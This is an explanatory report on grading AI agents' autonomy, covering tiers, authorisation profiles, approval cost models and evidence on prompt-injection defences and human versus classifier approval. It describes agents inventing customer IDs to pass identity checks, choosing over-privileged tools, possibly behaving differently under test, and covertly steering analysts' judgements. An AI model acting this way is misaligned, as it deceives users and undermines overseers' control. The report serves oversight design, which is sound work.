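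Reversibility probably deserves the most weight, because noticing a mistake only helps if someone can undo its consequences. That may be harder than undoing the action itself. IMDA gives the example of a change that leads to a contract or a sale. Similarly, an agent can cancel an order in its own company's database in a second, but the supplier may already have loaded the goods for delivery.

Scope of action corresponds to the action-space described earlier, so an agent scores better if it can only read or has only a few preset tools.

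Access to sensitive data needs its own score. IMDA applies the reversibility test only to agents that can modify something, so a read-only agent scores as low-risk on reversibility and scope. Yet if it shows one patient's medical history to another patient, nobody can undo the disclosure. The risk increases if the agent's memory can keep sensitive data between sessions.

IMDA includes autonomy among the likelihood factors, even though the level of autonomy is what the organisation is trying to decide. The organisation can get round this by proposing a level, scoring the task at that level, and lowering the level if the risk is too high. IMDA sets no weights or cut-off points, so two departments could score the same task differently. Agreeing on a few worked examples in advance would make their scores easier to compare.

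### The three tiers at Dayos

Dayos used a shorter list to sort its helpdesk agent's work into tiers, which are classes of tasks that share one permitted level of autonomy. Before the agent went live, the company scored every type of ticket on three criteria: how bad a mistake would be, whether somebody could undo the action, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Risk | Examples | What the agent may do |
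|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Low severity, fully reversible | Password resets, access requests, status inquiries | Propose a solution, adjust it until the user confirms, and close the ticket without an engineer |
| 2 | 30% | Moderate severity, partly reversible | Updates to the chart of accounts, corrections to the mapping between systems, failed connections | Check logs, query connected systems, identify the likely cause and propose a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything happens |
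| 3 | 10% | High severity, hard to reverse | Releases of software into live use, security changes, changes of permissions | Nothing |

The audit every two weeks replaces approval for Tier 1 actions. Dayos considers this sufficient because every Tier 1 action is reversible, so a mistake does no lasting damage.

That is convincing for a status inquiry but less so for a password reset. If the agent resets a password for an impostor, a second reset two weeks later will lock the impostor out but won't recover whatever they copied in the meantime. Asking the user to confirm the reset doesn't help, because the impostor would be the one confirming it. A company that copies these tiers should keep resets in Tier 1 only if it verifies the user's identity outside the conversation, for example with a code sent to a registered phone.

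Dayos reports that it retired its old ticketing software in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licensing costs. That figure doesn't account for the cost of building and running the agent, or the time engineers and reviewers spend checking it.

All of this comes from Dayos, which sells the platform that the agent runs on. According to IMDA, Tier 1 makes up 60 per cent of all tickets and the agent handles it automatically, but according to the product announcement in Alvinology's *Dayos Releases Athena* (2026), the agent resolves 60 per cent of Tier 1 tickets. If both figures are right, the agent resolves 36 per cent of all tickets without an engineer. IMDA's account gives no number of tickets, error rate or audit results, so it is useful as a design to adapt but provides little evidence of how well the design works.

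### Grading agents and recording their authority

MSD, the pharmaceutical company, assigns levels to agents instead of tickets. With 75,000 employees, it has too many possible uses for agents to give every use the same scrutiny, so it sorts agents into five levels of agency, based on factors such as their permissions, the data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a light review. Those in the middle need an AI impact assessment, and those above them go to the company's enterprise architecture reviewers, with testing where appropriate. The highest levels also depend on the enforcement layer that MSD is still building.

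MSD sets a separate limit for agents that come built into other companies' software. By default, these agents may act only within the vendor's own product. The vendor will have tested its agent there, but probably not in every combination with MSD's other systems.

The Singaporean bank OCBC uses an agent system for only one part of a job. Its private banking subsidiary, Bank of Singapore, has to document where clients' wealth comes from. The system reads tax submissions, annual reports, property documents and dividend statements, and drafts a memo. Each agent has a narrow task, such as extracting or checking information, and starts only when a predefined workflow triggers it. None has authority to make decisions about credit, risk or whether to accept a client.

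This corresponds to A2, where the main danger is that bad advice leads to a bad decision. A reviewer reading a fluent memo may not check it against the tax records. OCBC therefore has people check the work at the end and also after the agents assess the financial documents, when they can catch a wrong income figure before it is used in the memo.

An organisation with many agents also needs a consistent way to record what it has allowed each of them to do. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), produced with the consultancy Capgemini, proposes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile (ACAP) for each deployment. It has seven sections, filled in here for an invented helpdesk agent:

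| Section | Example entry |
|---|---|
| A. Identity and scope | Resolves staff IT tickets; does not handle security incidents; owned by the head of IT support |
| B. Operating context | Singapore office; staff directory and ticketing system; internal personal data |
| C. Authority and consequential events | May reset ordinary passwords; needs an engineer's approval to change a system connection; may never change permissions |
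| D. Controls and enforcement | The reset tool refuses administrators' accounts; an engineer can pause the agent |
| E. Evaluation evidence and promotion gates | Test results for this version; conditions for handling connection faults alone |
| F. Monitoring, incidents and change log | Alerts, past errors and every material change |
| G. Sign-offs and re-authorisation | Approved by the deployment and risk owners; next review in three months |

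Section C includes a register of consequential events, meaning outputs with a significant legal, financial, security or similar effect. Each entry records whether the event is reversible, which check it must pass, who approves it and where to escalate it. If a company uses the same agent in two workflows, each workflow needs its own profile, because an agent that may email colleagues in one may have no reason to email customers in the other. When one agent calls another, the second may do only what both profiles allow.

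The World Economic Forum describes faster deployment and lower risk as intended outcomes of the profile, but gives no results from organisations that have used it. It recommends including more or less detail in the profile depending on the risk. This is sensible, because a seven-part record for an agent that summarises internal meetings would soon go out of date.

### Moving a task up or down

An organisation should expect to revise the level of autonomy it first assigns to an agent, because that choice relies on tests and guesses. Under graduated autonomy, an agent starts with little autonomy and gains more as evidence accumulates. The World Economic Forum wants organisations to set the conditions for an increase, called promotion gates, before launch. The agent has to perform consistently in tests that cover high-impact edge cases, and monitoring has to show that it is stable in live use.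 The deployment owner and the risk owner then approve the change.

The amount of evidence needed depends on how much error the task can tolerate. Suppose a helpdesk agent has proposed 300 corrections to system mappings, and engineers found them all correct. If the cases are independent and typical of future work, the true error rate could still be as high as 1 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. (This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of faultless cases.) A 1 per cent error rate may be acceptable if an engineer can restore a mapping in five minutes. If the organisation can accept only one failure in 10,000, it would need about 30,000 faultless cases, which few helpdesks will ever collect.

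The count should cover the agent's proposals as they were before engineers corrected them. In a tier that requires human approval, engineers fix mistakes before anyone is affected, so the results look better than the agent's own work. Acceptance rates can also mislead, because engineers who have stopped reading the proposals will accept everything. Someone else should therefore check a sample independently. The count applies to only one version of the agent. After a change of model, the old cases are still informative, but the organisation can't simply add new cases to the old count.

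A good record lowers the estimated likelihood of failure but doesn't reduce the impact, so for a high-severity task the organisation should also look for ways to limit the damage. ExxonMobil links any extension of its data agent's autonomy to better means of reversing the agent's actions. In its oilfield system, individual tasks may advance to A3 if they are bounded and reversible and fixed software checks can verify the results. Dayos plans to reconsider some Tier 3 actions once safeguards such as real-time anomaly detection have been shown to work. But its agent doesn't handle Tier 3 tickets, so it builds no record on them. To build one, the agent could write proposals that nobody carries out, and engineers could compare these with their own decisions.

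Lowering autonomy should require less proof and fewer signatures than raising it. In the mapping example, if the error rate were 1 per cent, three or more errors in the next 50 cases would occur by chance only about 1.4 per cent of the time. That many errors is enough reason to restore human approval while somebody investigates. The person on call should be able to do this alone, and for one type of ticket, so that a problem with mappings doesn't stop status inquiries as well.

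Some changes call for a reassessment before any error occurs. Besides new tools and odd behaviour, the World Economic Forum lists new jurisdictions and a material change in scope. It treats some signs as urgent, such as an agent accumulating unusual data or login credentials, or trying to influence what its supervisors see. In those cases the organisation should contain the agent at once and investigate afterwards.

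### A reversible action repeated ten thousand times

Organisations usually assign tiers to single actions, but agents can repeat an action very quickly. Suppose the helpdesk agent misreads a security notice and resets 10,000 employees' passwords overnight. Each reset is a Tier 1 action, but together they stop the company from working. If staff need three minutes to restore each account, the repair takes 500 hours of staff time.

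Even reversible actions can do lasting damage if errors accumulate slowly and nobody notices which actions to reverse. If the agent makes 10,000 resets over a year and gets 1 per cent of them wrong, there are 100 bad resets to find. They are easy to correct once found, but a random audit sample of 50 resets has about a 60 per cent chance of containing none of them.

The tier should therefore include a volume limit. For instance, the agent might handle up to 20 resets an hour alone, after which the reset tool blocks further calls until an engineer has checked the activity. IMDA recommends rate limits, and the World Economic Forum also recommends spending caps, because an agent stuck in a loop can run up a large bill. The limit should apply to the combined use of all agents that share a tool. Otherwise, ten agents that each stay just below it can do ten times the damage of one. Before permitting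 large batches, the organisation should test whether it can reverse a whole batch automatically.

### A task whose tier becomes clear midway

The payroll ticket described earlier is harder to place because nobody knows at first whether the employee needs a new password, which is a Tier 1 problem at Dayos, or has lost her permission, which is a Tier 3 problem. The company lists access requests in Tier 1 and permission changes in Tier 3, which is ambiguous because granting access often means changing permissions.

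At Dayos, the agent itself classifies each ticket. If that classification alone determines the tier, the agent is in effect deciding how closely people will supervise it. Feng and colleagues say it is still an open question how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval.

Attaching tiers to actions as well as tickets is safer. The agent can then begin any ticket by looking things up, which carries little risk if its access to data is narrow. When it tries to change something, the tier of that action applies. Similarly, Tencent's coding assistant can by default read files freely but needs approval to modify them. If the helpdesk agent has no tool for changing permissions, it cannot restore the employee's access to payroll, however it classifies her ticket. A wrong classification then delays her, but an engineer still decides whether to restore her access.

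The agent may move a task to a stricter tier on its own, but only a person or a fixed rule should move it to a looser one. Otherwise, an attacker could plant text in a ticket to make the agent classify the job as routine. Rating each action separately will still miss some problems, because several low-tier steps can break a rule when combined. The organisation therefore also needs the checks on sequences described earlier.

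The agent should also finish its diagnosis before it changes anything. If it resets the employee's password before discovering the missing permission, the engineer takes over an account that has already changed. The handover note should list every change the agent has made, or the engineer may mistake the new password for part of the original fault.

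## What restricting an agent costs and what it prevents

Sorting tasks into tiers is a compromise between two positions, each based on assumptions that hold for only some tasks. Security agencies want organisations to restrict agents tightly until they can be sure how agents will behave. Vendors and many users reply that tight limits waste much of what agents can do, and that staff find ways round them.

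### The case for restriction

The advice of the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners to keep agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks rests on three premises:

1. Nobody can yet give reliable assurance about how an agent will behave.
2. Without that assurance, an organisation should put containing harm ahead of efficiency.
3. Containing harm means keeping agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks.

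The agencies point out that methods for testing agents are immature. Results can change with small changes in wording, the tests capture only some of the conditions of live use, and an agent may behave differently during a test. Employers give staff risky work without being able to guarantee their behaviour, and a deployer likewise needs only a failure rate that is low enough for the task. It can estimate that rate from supervised runs for common errors, but not for very rare ones or for attacks, because an attacker looks for the one input that the agent handles badly. Copies of an agent can also all make the same mistake at once, whereas employees tend to make different ones.

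Putting containment ahead of efficiency makes sense only if working without the agent is fairly safe, and it may not be. If no agent installs a security patch, the patch waits for a technician, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime. Technicians make mistakes too. The agencies' priority is easiest to justify in critical infrastructure and defence, which they mention first, because a single failure there could do harm that far outweighs years of saved labour. It is harder to justify for low-stakes tasks such as booking meeting rooms.

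The agencies' own guidance recommends human approval for high-impact actions and suggests increasing an agent's independence in stages. An organisation that only ever gave agents low-risk work would have little use for either measure, so the restriction to low-risk tasks is best read as a starting point. Moving beyond it safely depends on the approvals working. If reviewers let most dangerous actions through, requiring their approval does little to make a high-risk task safer.

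### The case for latitude

The opposing argument also has three premises:

1. Agents can do valuable work that tight limits prevent.
2. Staff work around tight limits, so the limits prevent less harm than they seem to.
3. The harm that the limits do prevent is worth less than the work they cost.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article published by the AI company Anthropic, describes how customers of its coding agent, Claude Code, use "auto mode", in which an action classifier replaces most approval prompts. At one customer, the self-driving technology company Nuro, an engineer started an agent at 10 p.m. It ran until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. If the agent had needed approval for a command at 10.05, it would have waited all night. But somebody still has to review the pull requests, which may be wrong or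 not worth having. Because output is easier to count than value, an organisation can easily overestimate how much useful work its limits prevent.

There is good evidence that people dislike approval prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Nuro's engineers hated them, although the company considered it too dangerous to skip the checks altogether. At Gusto, frequent prompts were pushing engineers towards bypassing the checks entirely. This is a reason to avoid limits that staff can switch off, but not necessarily strict ones. Employees can't get past a missing permission by approving a prompt unread, but they might paste the company's data into a personal account with another agent, where the company has neither controls nor logs. A strict limit therefore works better if the organisation also offers an approved way to get the job done.

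Whether a restriction prevents enough harm to justify the lost work depends on the task. One of the Gusto engineers in Vorwerck's article uses auto mode for most work, but checks every action by hand when the agent is changing production infrastructure, the live systems the business runs on.

### A model of the choice

A simple model shows when each side is right. Suppose a deployer can ban an agent from a task, let it run freely, or have a person approve its work. The model has five quantities:

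- *v* is the value of a completed task.
- *r* is the cost of reviewing it.
- *p* is the probability of a harmful error.
- *L* is the loss that such an error causes.
- *c* is the share of errors that the reviewer catches.

A ban yields 0. Running freely yields v − pL on average, and approval yields v − r − p(1 − c)L. Approval therefore costs r and prevents an expected loss of pcL, so it beats free running only if

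c > r/(pL)

For illustration, let v = $10, r = $3 and p = 0.001. The table uses catch rates of 13.6 and 89 per cent, taken from Anthropic's test of human and automated approval on dangerous coding commands (described in the next section). These rates may not apply to other work.

| | Loss of $5,000 per error | Loss of $20,000 per error |
|---|---|---|
| **Ban** | $0 | $0 |
| **Free running** | $5.00 | −$10.00 |
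| **Approval, 13.6% of errors caught** | $2.68 | −$10.28 |
| **Approval, 89% of errors caught** | $6.45 | $4.80 |

If an error costs $5,000, a reviewer has to catch more than 60 per cent of errors to be worth paying for. The inattentive reviewer costs $3 per task and prevents only 68 cents of expected loss, so the company would do better with no reviewer. If an error costs $20,000, the company loses money when the agent runs without review and slightly more when the reviewer is inattentive, so a ban is better unless the reviewer is attentive.

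Approval also has to beat the ban, which requires

c > 1 − (v − r)/(pL)

If an error loses the company $20,000, using the agent with approval is better than not using it only if the reviewer catches more than 65 per cent of errors. Approval is better than letting the agent act without it once the reviewer catches 15 per cent. A reviewer who catches 40 per cent is therefore better than no reviewer, but the company would do better still not to use the agent. A company that introduces approval may miss this because it will see its errors fall and may conclude that approval works.

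*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) presents a related model, in which the deployer chooses what share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. Unreviewed errors carry over into later actions, so the expected harm per action grows as that share increases. The best share is

a* = (cᵣ − h)/(2βh)

where cᵣ is the cost of reviewing an action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed one, and β measures how strongly errors spread. The formula applies when h is below cᵣ and the result is between 0 and 1. In the paper's examples, the best unreviewed share is 78 per cent when harm is a third of the review cost, 8 per cent when it is four-fifths, and zero when it exceeds the review cost. The authors call the model conceptual and did not estimate it from data.

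In the paper's model, review seems to catch every error. With a loss of $5,000 per error and an error probability of 0.001, the expected loss is $5 per task. That is more than the $3 cost of review, so under the model every task should be reviewed. With the inattentive reviewer, reviewing every task would cut the value of each from $5 to $2.68. Deployers should measure what share of errors their reviewers catch before deciding how much to review.

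### What the model leaves out

Very rare, very large losses can change the result. Suppose each task also carries a one-in-ten-million chance of a $50 million loss, for instance because the agent deletes a database and its backups. That adds $5 to the expected loss per task, which cancels the gain from letting the agent run freely in the $5,000 case. No deployer could measure such a small probability by testing. A company that could not survive losing $50 million should give the risk more weight than $5, because it would not be around to earn the gains that offset the loss on average.

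The model also treats each task separately, so it doesn't account for errors that occur together. At 10,000 tasks a month and $5,000 per error, a company would expect about ten errors a month, which would cost $50,000 of the $100,000 the tasks are worth. If the errors came in bursts, with 100 in one month out of ten and none in the others, the average would be the same, but the company would lose a net $400,000 in the bad month.

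Agents' errors do seem to come in bursts. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) analysed records of coding agents and a set of test runs, and found that statistical models predicted further incidents better when they took recent ones into account. A deployer should therefore treat an error as a sign that the chance of another may have risen, and tighten its checks for a while even if the long-run average looks acceptable.

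Reviewing one task can also make other reviews worse. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) gives the example of a code reviewer who re-checks a reliable module and so has less capacity for a fragile one. A company that starts requiring approval for a safe task may, without noticing, catch fewer errors in a dangerous one.

Banning the agent has zero value only if nobody else does the work. If an employee can do the task at a net value of $4, the agent's net value has to be more than $4 to justify using it. In the $5,000 case, letting the agent run freely would still exceed that, but by only $1.

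### How much work security limits prevent

Researchers have recently measured how many tasks agents fail to complete because of defences against prompt injection. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, built 60 tasks involving shopping, code repositories and everyday chores. In each one the agent has to change its plan along the way and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source, such as a checkout page that asks the user to log in first. They tested ten defences, first without any attack and then with planted instructions. The results for four of them, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent's model, were as follows:

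| Defence | How it works | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| **Spotlighting** | Marks outside text so that the model treats it with caution | 58.3% | 16.9% |
| **DRIFT** | Plans at the start and checks later departures from the plan | 36.7% | 1.1% |
| **Progent** | Adjusts the agent's access to tools as it works | 25.0% | 1.6% |
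| **CaMeL** | Turns the user's request into a fixed program before reading outside data | 0% | 0% |

The difference between no defence and Spotlighting is only four of the 60 tasks and may be chance. The drop under the other three defences is much larger. CaMeL completed nothing because a program written in advance has no step for a login request that the agent discovers later. It did well on AgentDojo, an older set of tests in which only 6 of 97 tasks require a change of plan. How much a strict limit reduces an agent's usefulness therefore depends heavily on the work. A payroll agent that follows the same steps every month should lose little under a fixed plan, while a helpdesk agent that has to diagnose faults could lose most of its usefulness.

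Li and colleagues told the agents to finish every task without asking the user for confirmation, because agents otherwise tended to stop and ask. The results therefore show how much limits reduce task completion when nobody is available to help. In a company, agents would ask a colleague about some of the tasks that failed here, which is slower but can still get them done. The main results also come from older models, although the paper reports that the defences still did poorly with newer ones such as GPT-5.1.

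Better defences may reduce task completion much less. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) starts by trusting only the user's request. Whenever a tool returns text, a small model splits it into pieces and keeps only those the task needs. It would keep a login request, for example, but remove an unrelated instruction to forward the user's emails. On Li and colleagues' tasks with GPT-4o, successful attacks fell from 37.8 to 4.37 per cent, while task completion rose by 10 per cent. Zhang and Lu were testing their own method, and an attacker who knew about it would try to make planted instructions look relevant to the task. Still, the result is evidence that security can improve without reducing task completion.

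The value of blocking an agent's actions depends largely on whether the agent can still complete its task within the rules. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on customer service tasks for an airline and a retailer. In one design, a checker compared each proposed action with company policy and sent rejected actions back for revision. It blocked non-compliant actions in up to 94 per cent of episodes, but in most settings agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks without breaking a rule. After a block, at most 21 per cent of episodes succeeded. Designs with a checker also used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text by which model use is usually priced, as those without one.

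Sah and colleagues used two small models, and larger ones would probably recover more often. The checker was also weaker than a real enforced rule, because if it rejected three attempts in a row, the system let the last one through so that the episode could continue. In many violations, agents invented a customer's ID to get past an identity check. A lookup in the customer database could have prevented this without relying on a model's judgement.

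Giving an agent a permitted way to continue seems to save much of the work that restrictions would otherwise block. Systems that track where information came from may stop an agent from sending anything for the rest of a task once it has read an untrusted web page. When the system in *APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues, 2026) refuses an action, it instead lists ways to continue, such as getting approval for that one action. The agent can also read the page in a separate, temporary session that passes back only answers in a fixed format. With these protections, agents completed between 64.2 and 91 per cent of tasks, and no attack succeeded in 1,320 test runs. The corresponding author works for a vendor, Archestra, and the tests covered only attacks that the researchers chose.

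*The Detour Is the Danger* (2026) found a similar benefit when a protection service broke down. In small samples using GPT-4o mini, agents completed 9 of 35 tasks when the system only blocked unprotected actions, but 21 of 33 when it also helped them recover. In another part of the study, agents carried on with weaker protection after a fault 314 times and still completed the task in 284 of those cases, so a deployer can't judge security by completion rates.

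### Limits on permissions

Narrower permissions also reduce output, because it is hard to predict what a task will need. In *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, Noyan (2026) tested a classifier that reads each task description before the agent starts and grants only the permissions it expects the task to require. On 100 tasks from an invented company with six departments, limits by department removed 27.9 per cent of the risk-weighted exposure created by granting every permission, and adding the classifier raised this to 84.4 per cent.

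However, Noyan's classifier withheld at least one needed permission from 21 per cent of the tasks, more than twice the 10 per cent maximum Noyan had set for real use. The 84.4 per cent figure includes these wrongly removed permissions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld needed permissions from only 11 per cent of tasks, but it gave 42 per cent of tasks more permissions than they needed, compared with 23 per cent for Noyan's classifier.

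Putting these figures into the value model requires the large assumption that the expected loss falls by 84.4 per cent, in line with the exposure. This is only a guess, because Noyan measured permissions and not losses. If the 21 per cent of tasks simply fail, the agent delivers $7.90 of value per task instead of $10. The restricted agent is then worth $7.12 per task at a loss of $5,000 and $4.78 at $20,000. That is about as good as attentive review or better, and it doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive. The company could recover some of the failed tasks by letting the agent request a missing permission.

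It seems unwise to avoid the drawbacks of restricting an agent by granting it broad permissions and relying on it to use only what it needs. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test across 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose a tool with excessive privileges more than 30 per cent of the time when a less privileged one would have been enough.

### When instructions help and when they get in the way

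Long instructions can reduce an agent's output even if they forbid nothing it needs to do. Johnson and Naimi (2026), in *When Agent Governance Helps*, condensed a governance framework into a procedure of about 5,200 characters that set out how to work through a case and which decisions to leave to people. They compared the same agent's results with and without this procedure placed before its task.

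The tasks came from a healthcare administration simulation with 87 tools. They covered prior authorisation (asking an insurer to approve a treatment), utilisation management (deciding such requests for the insurer) and care management (coordinating a patient's care). An attempt passed only if it met every required check.

| Model and task | Passed without the procedure | Passed with it |
|---|---|---|
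| **Claude Opus 4.8**, prior authorisation | 6 of 25 | 10 of 25 |
| **Claude Opus 4.8**, utilisation management | 2 of 25 | 4 of 25 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro**, prior authorisation | 3 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol**, prior authorisation | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol**, care management | 6 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| **Qwen3.6 (35B)**, prior authorisation and utilisation management | 2 of 20 | 1 of 20 |

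Qwen3.6, the smallest model in the table, passed 4 of 20 tasks, up from 2, with a single sentence telling it to re-read every record it wrote to confirm that the change had been saved. Johnson and Naimi suggest that a long procedure uses capacity the model needs for the task, so only a model with capacity to spare can benefit. This is plausible, but the samples are small, each agent tried each task once, and the improvement could easily be chance.

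More specific instructions helped more. Opus 4.8 passed 17 of 25 prior authorisation cases when it also received a description of what each finished case had to contain, based on that case's policy and published standards. Johnson and Naimi had refined these descriptions using failures on the same 25 cases, which may have inflated the result. When they removed the case-specific facts from the descriptions, the model passed 12.

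The wording of a rule could also lead an agent to the wrong decision. The procedure told agents to drive each case to its correct final status, and one model kept submitting requests that it should have held back. Telling the model that it was allowed to override a tool's recommendation made no difference. But when the researchers rewrote the paragraph to present refusing, gathering more information and escalating as equally complete outcomes, the case that had been hardest to fix went from failing to passing. Anyone who writes instructions for an agent should check whether the wording implies that stopping is a failure.

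The experiment covers only part of what deployers mean by governance. It fully included 8 of the framework's 26 components and left out enforced rules and human approval. It therefore offers guidance on writing prompts, but can't show whether the benefits of restricting an agent's access outweigh the drawbacks.

### How often users switch off the checks

Anthropic's figures from August 2026 show that 62 per cent of Claude Code users had either used the mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" on a prompt for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer. The combined figure doesn't show how many people did each, and bypassing every check is a much bigger step than silencing one kind of prompt. A clearer figure is that 25 per cent of interactive sessions start with permission checks off.

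By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of the command-line version had also created a standing rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python, which is almost the same as allowing everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data just as a shell command can.

Anthropic's figures show that a deployer can't assume people will see the approval prompts it relies on. In the $20,000 example, attentive approval is worth $4.80 per task. If a quarter of the tasks ran with the checks off, the average would fall to $1.10, because each unchecked task loses $10. The figures don't prove that staff are breaking their employers' rules. Claude Code offers the settings that skip the prompts, and using them may be reasonable in a sandbox that holds nothing valuable. Anthropic also published the figures to support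 its decision to replace most prompts with a classifier.

### From more output to more value

Anthropic also reports that users of auto mode on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25 per cent more pull requests. The comparison was not randomised, and developers who adopt a new mode early may already produce more than their colleagues, or may switch to it when they have a lot of routine work. The true effect of removing the prompts could be smaller or larger than 25 per cent.

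Even a real increase in pull requests may add little value. If a team opens 125 a week instead of 100, but its reviewers can still check only 100, the extra 25 wait in a queue. If the reviewers speed up to clear it, they may miss more errors. The extra changes may also be less useful than the other 100, since most teams do their most important work first.

AI assistance also does not always speed up the work. Johnson and Naimi cite a controlled study from 2025 in which experienced developers working on mature software were about 19 per cent slower with AI. The tools have improved since then, so the figure is weak evidence about current agents, but it is a reason to measure gains rather than assume them.

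Value is easiest to establish when the result can be measured directly. Nuro gives its overnight agents tasks with a clear score, such as reducing a program's memory use, so it can tell in the morning whether they achieved anything. Other deployers could count support tickets that stay closed, or features that customers use. To find out how much value is lost to a limit, a company could loosen it for randomly chosen teams and compare their results with the other teams', including the time spent on review and the cost of any errors. The difference in finished work is the figure to use for v, and it may be much smaller than the difference in pull requests.

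## Human approval and automated approval of agent actions

Requiring approval is worthwhile only if the approver catches enough of the harmful actions. In experiments, human approvers have caught from about one in seven to more than half of them, depending on what they had to judge and how often. An organisation can improve on the lower figure by asking people to make fewer, better-chosen decisions, and it can leave routine ones to an action classifier.

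### Four forms of oversight

Suppose a finance department uses an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The agent reads the ledger, emails reminders, adds late fees and suspends accounts that remain unpaid. A person could oversee it in four ways.

If a person must approve each action, the agent waits for an answer before every reminder, fee and suspension. This can prevent any single mistake, but the person has to make hundreds of decisions, most of them about harmless emails.

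If a person approves the plan, the agent first sets out what it intends to do, such as reminding every customer who is more than 30 days late and charging them the contractual fee. A finance officer may notice that the plan should leave out customers who dispute their bills, which is much harder to notice when approving reminders one at a time. But a plan can't cover what the agent discovers later, so the agent should stop and ask for approval again before doing anything the plan didn't include.

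With monitoring, the agent works while a person watches and can interrupt it. An officer who spots a wrong fee on the tenth account can stop the agent before it emails the next 300 customers, but the first ten have already received the email. Monitoring works only if somebody is watching and can react faster than the damage builds up.

An audit checks finished work, usually a sample of it. It comes too late to prevent errors in the cases it examines, but it can reveal a pattern of errors. It suits actions that staff can reverse, such as charging a fee, which they can refund.

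The department could combine all four by approving the plan and each suspension, monitoring the fees and auditing the reminders, but products don't always make this easy. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which reviews 21 research proposals and five commercial agents, finds that users can often avoid constant prompts only by relying on an automated reviewer they have little or no control over.

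### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many approval prompts. Automation bias is the tendency to trust an automated system too much, especially after it has worked well. Both can lead to careless approvals, but they need different remedies. Sending fewer prompts reduces fatigue but may not prevent automation bias, because a reviewer who gets one prompt a day may still approve it without checking if the agent has been right for months.

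*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to the damage in 105. In 80 reports, the user had set the agent to run without prompts, and in 31, the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do (a few reports involved both). Because the collection contains only failures, it can't show how often approval works. The reports do show that user fatigue is only part of the problem, since even an alert reviewer can't judge a command when the prompt names a program without describing its effects.

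Informed approval is harder with agents than with earlier software. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that few people read the permission screens of ordinary apps, and adds that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. A request to approve a $40 late fee looks fine unless the reviewer knows that the customer disputed the invoice last week.

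The best recent evidence of automation bias among experts comes from an experiment by three Anthropic researchers, reported in Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*. Fifty analysts used a coding agent to evaluate an invented advice programme for farms, and each evaluation involved four choices of method. For each choice, the researchers secretly told the agent to favour one of two reasonable options, picked at random. The analysts chose the favoured option 86 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent expected if the agent had no influence. Analysts who had already stated a preference changed it in 60 per cent of cases when the agent argued for the other option, and in 6 per cent when it agreed with them.

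TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* points out that both options in the experiment were always defensible, so following a sound argument was not a failure of judgement. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the analysts would have accepted bad advice. The effect on the final recommendation was also smaller, with 54 per cent recommending that the programme be expanded when the agent favoured this and 36 per cent when it didn't. But 77 per cent of the analysts later repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15 per cent said where these came from. A reviewer who reads an agent's case for its own action may therefore believe they reached the conclusion independently.

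### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic tested human approval directly by hiring 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 per cent. The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers stopped about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

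The results suggest that having a person check whatever the classifier allows would add very little. The testers stopped only six of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which would raise the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If people's catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16.

These figures have several limits. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it was damaged, so engineers protecting a live system would probably be more careful. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands either side refused in this experiment, and an approver that refused everything would have scored 100 per cent. It also doesn't say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random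 point. If it didn't, some of the fall from 17 to 5 per cent could be because testers who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, and takes this as a sign that many click without reading. The percentage alone can't establish that, because if 20 of every 10,000 proposed actions were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.8 per cent. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that practitioners' repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and pressure to deliver rather than trust, so software shouldn't treat them as permission for future actions.

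Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents. This suggests that they read plans, which arrive less often than requests to approve individual actions and describe the work in terms users can dispute. They would not necessarily catch 39 per cent of dangerous plans, because users may reject a plan only because they want a different approach.

The classifier also did better in Anthropic's data from real use. Among sessions that the company's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, a model graded the sessions, and the flagged sessions may not resemble the rest. Engineers who handle the riskiest systems may prefer manual approval, which alone could produce this difference.

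### An independent experiment with people outside software

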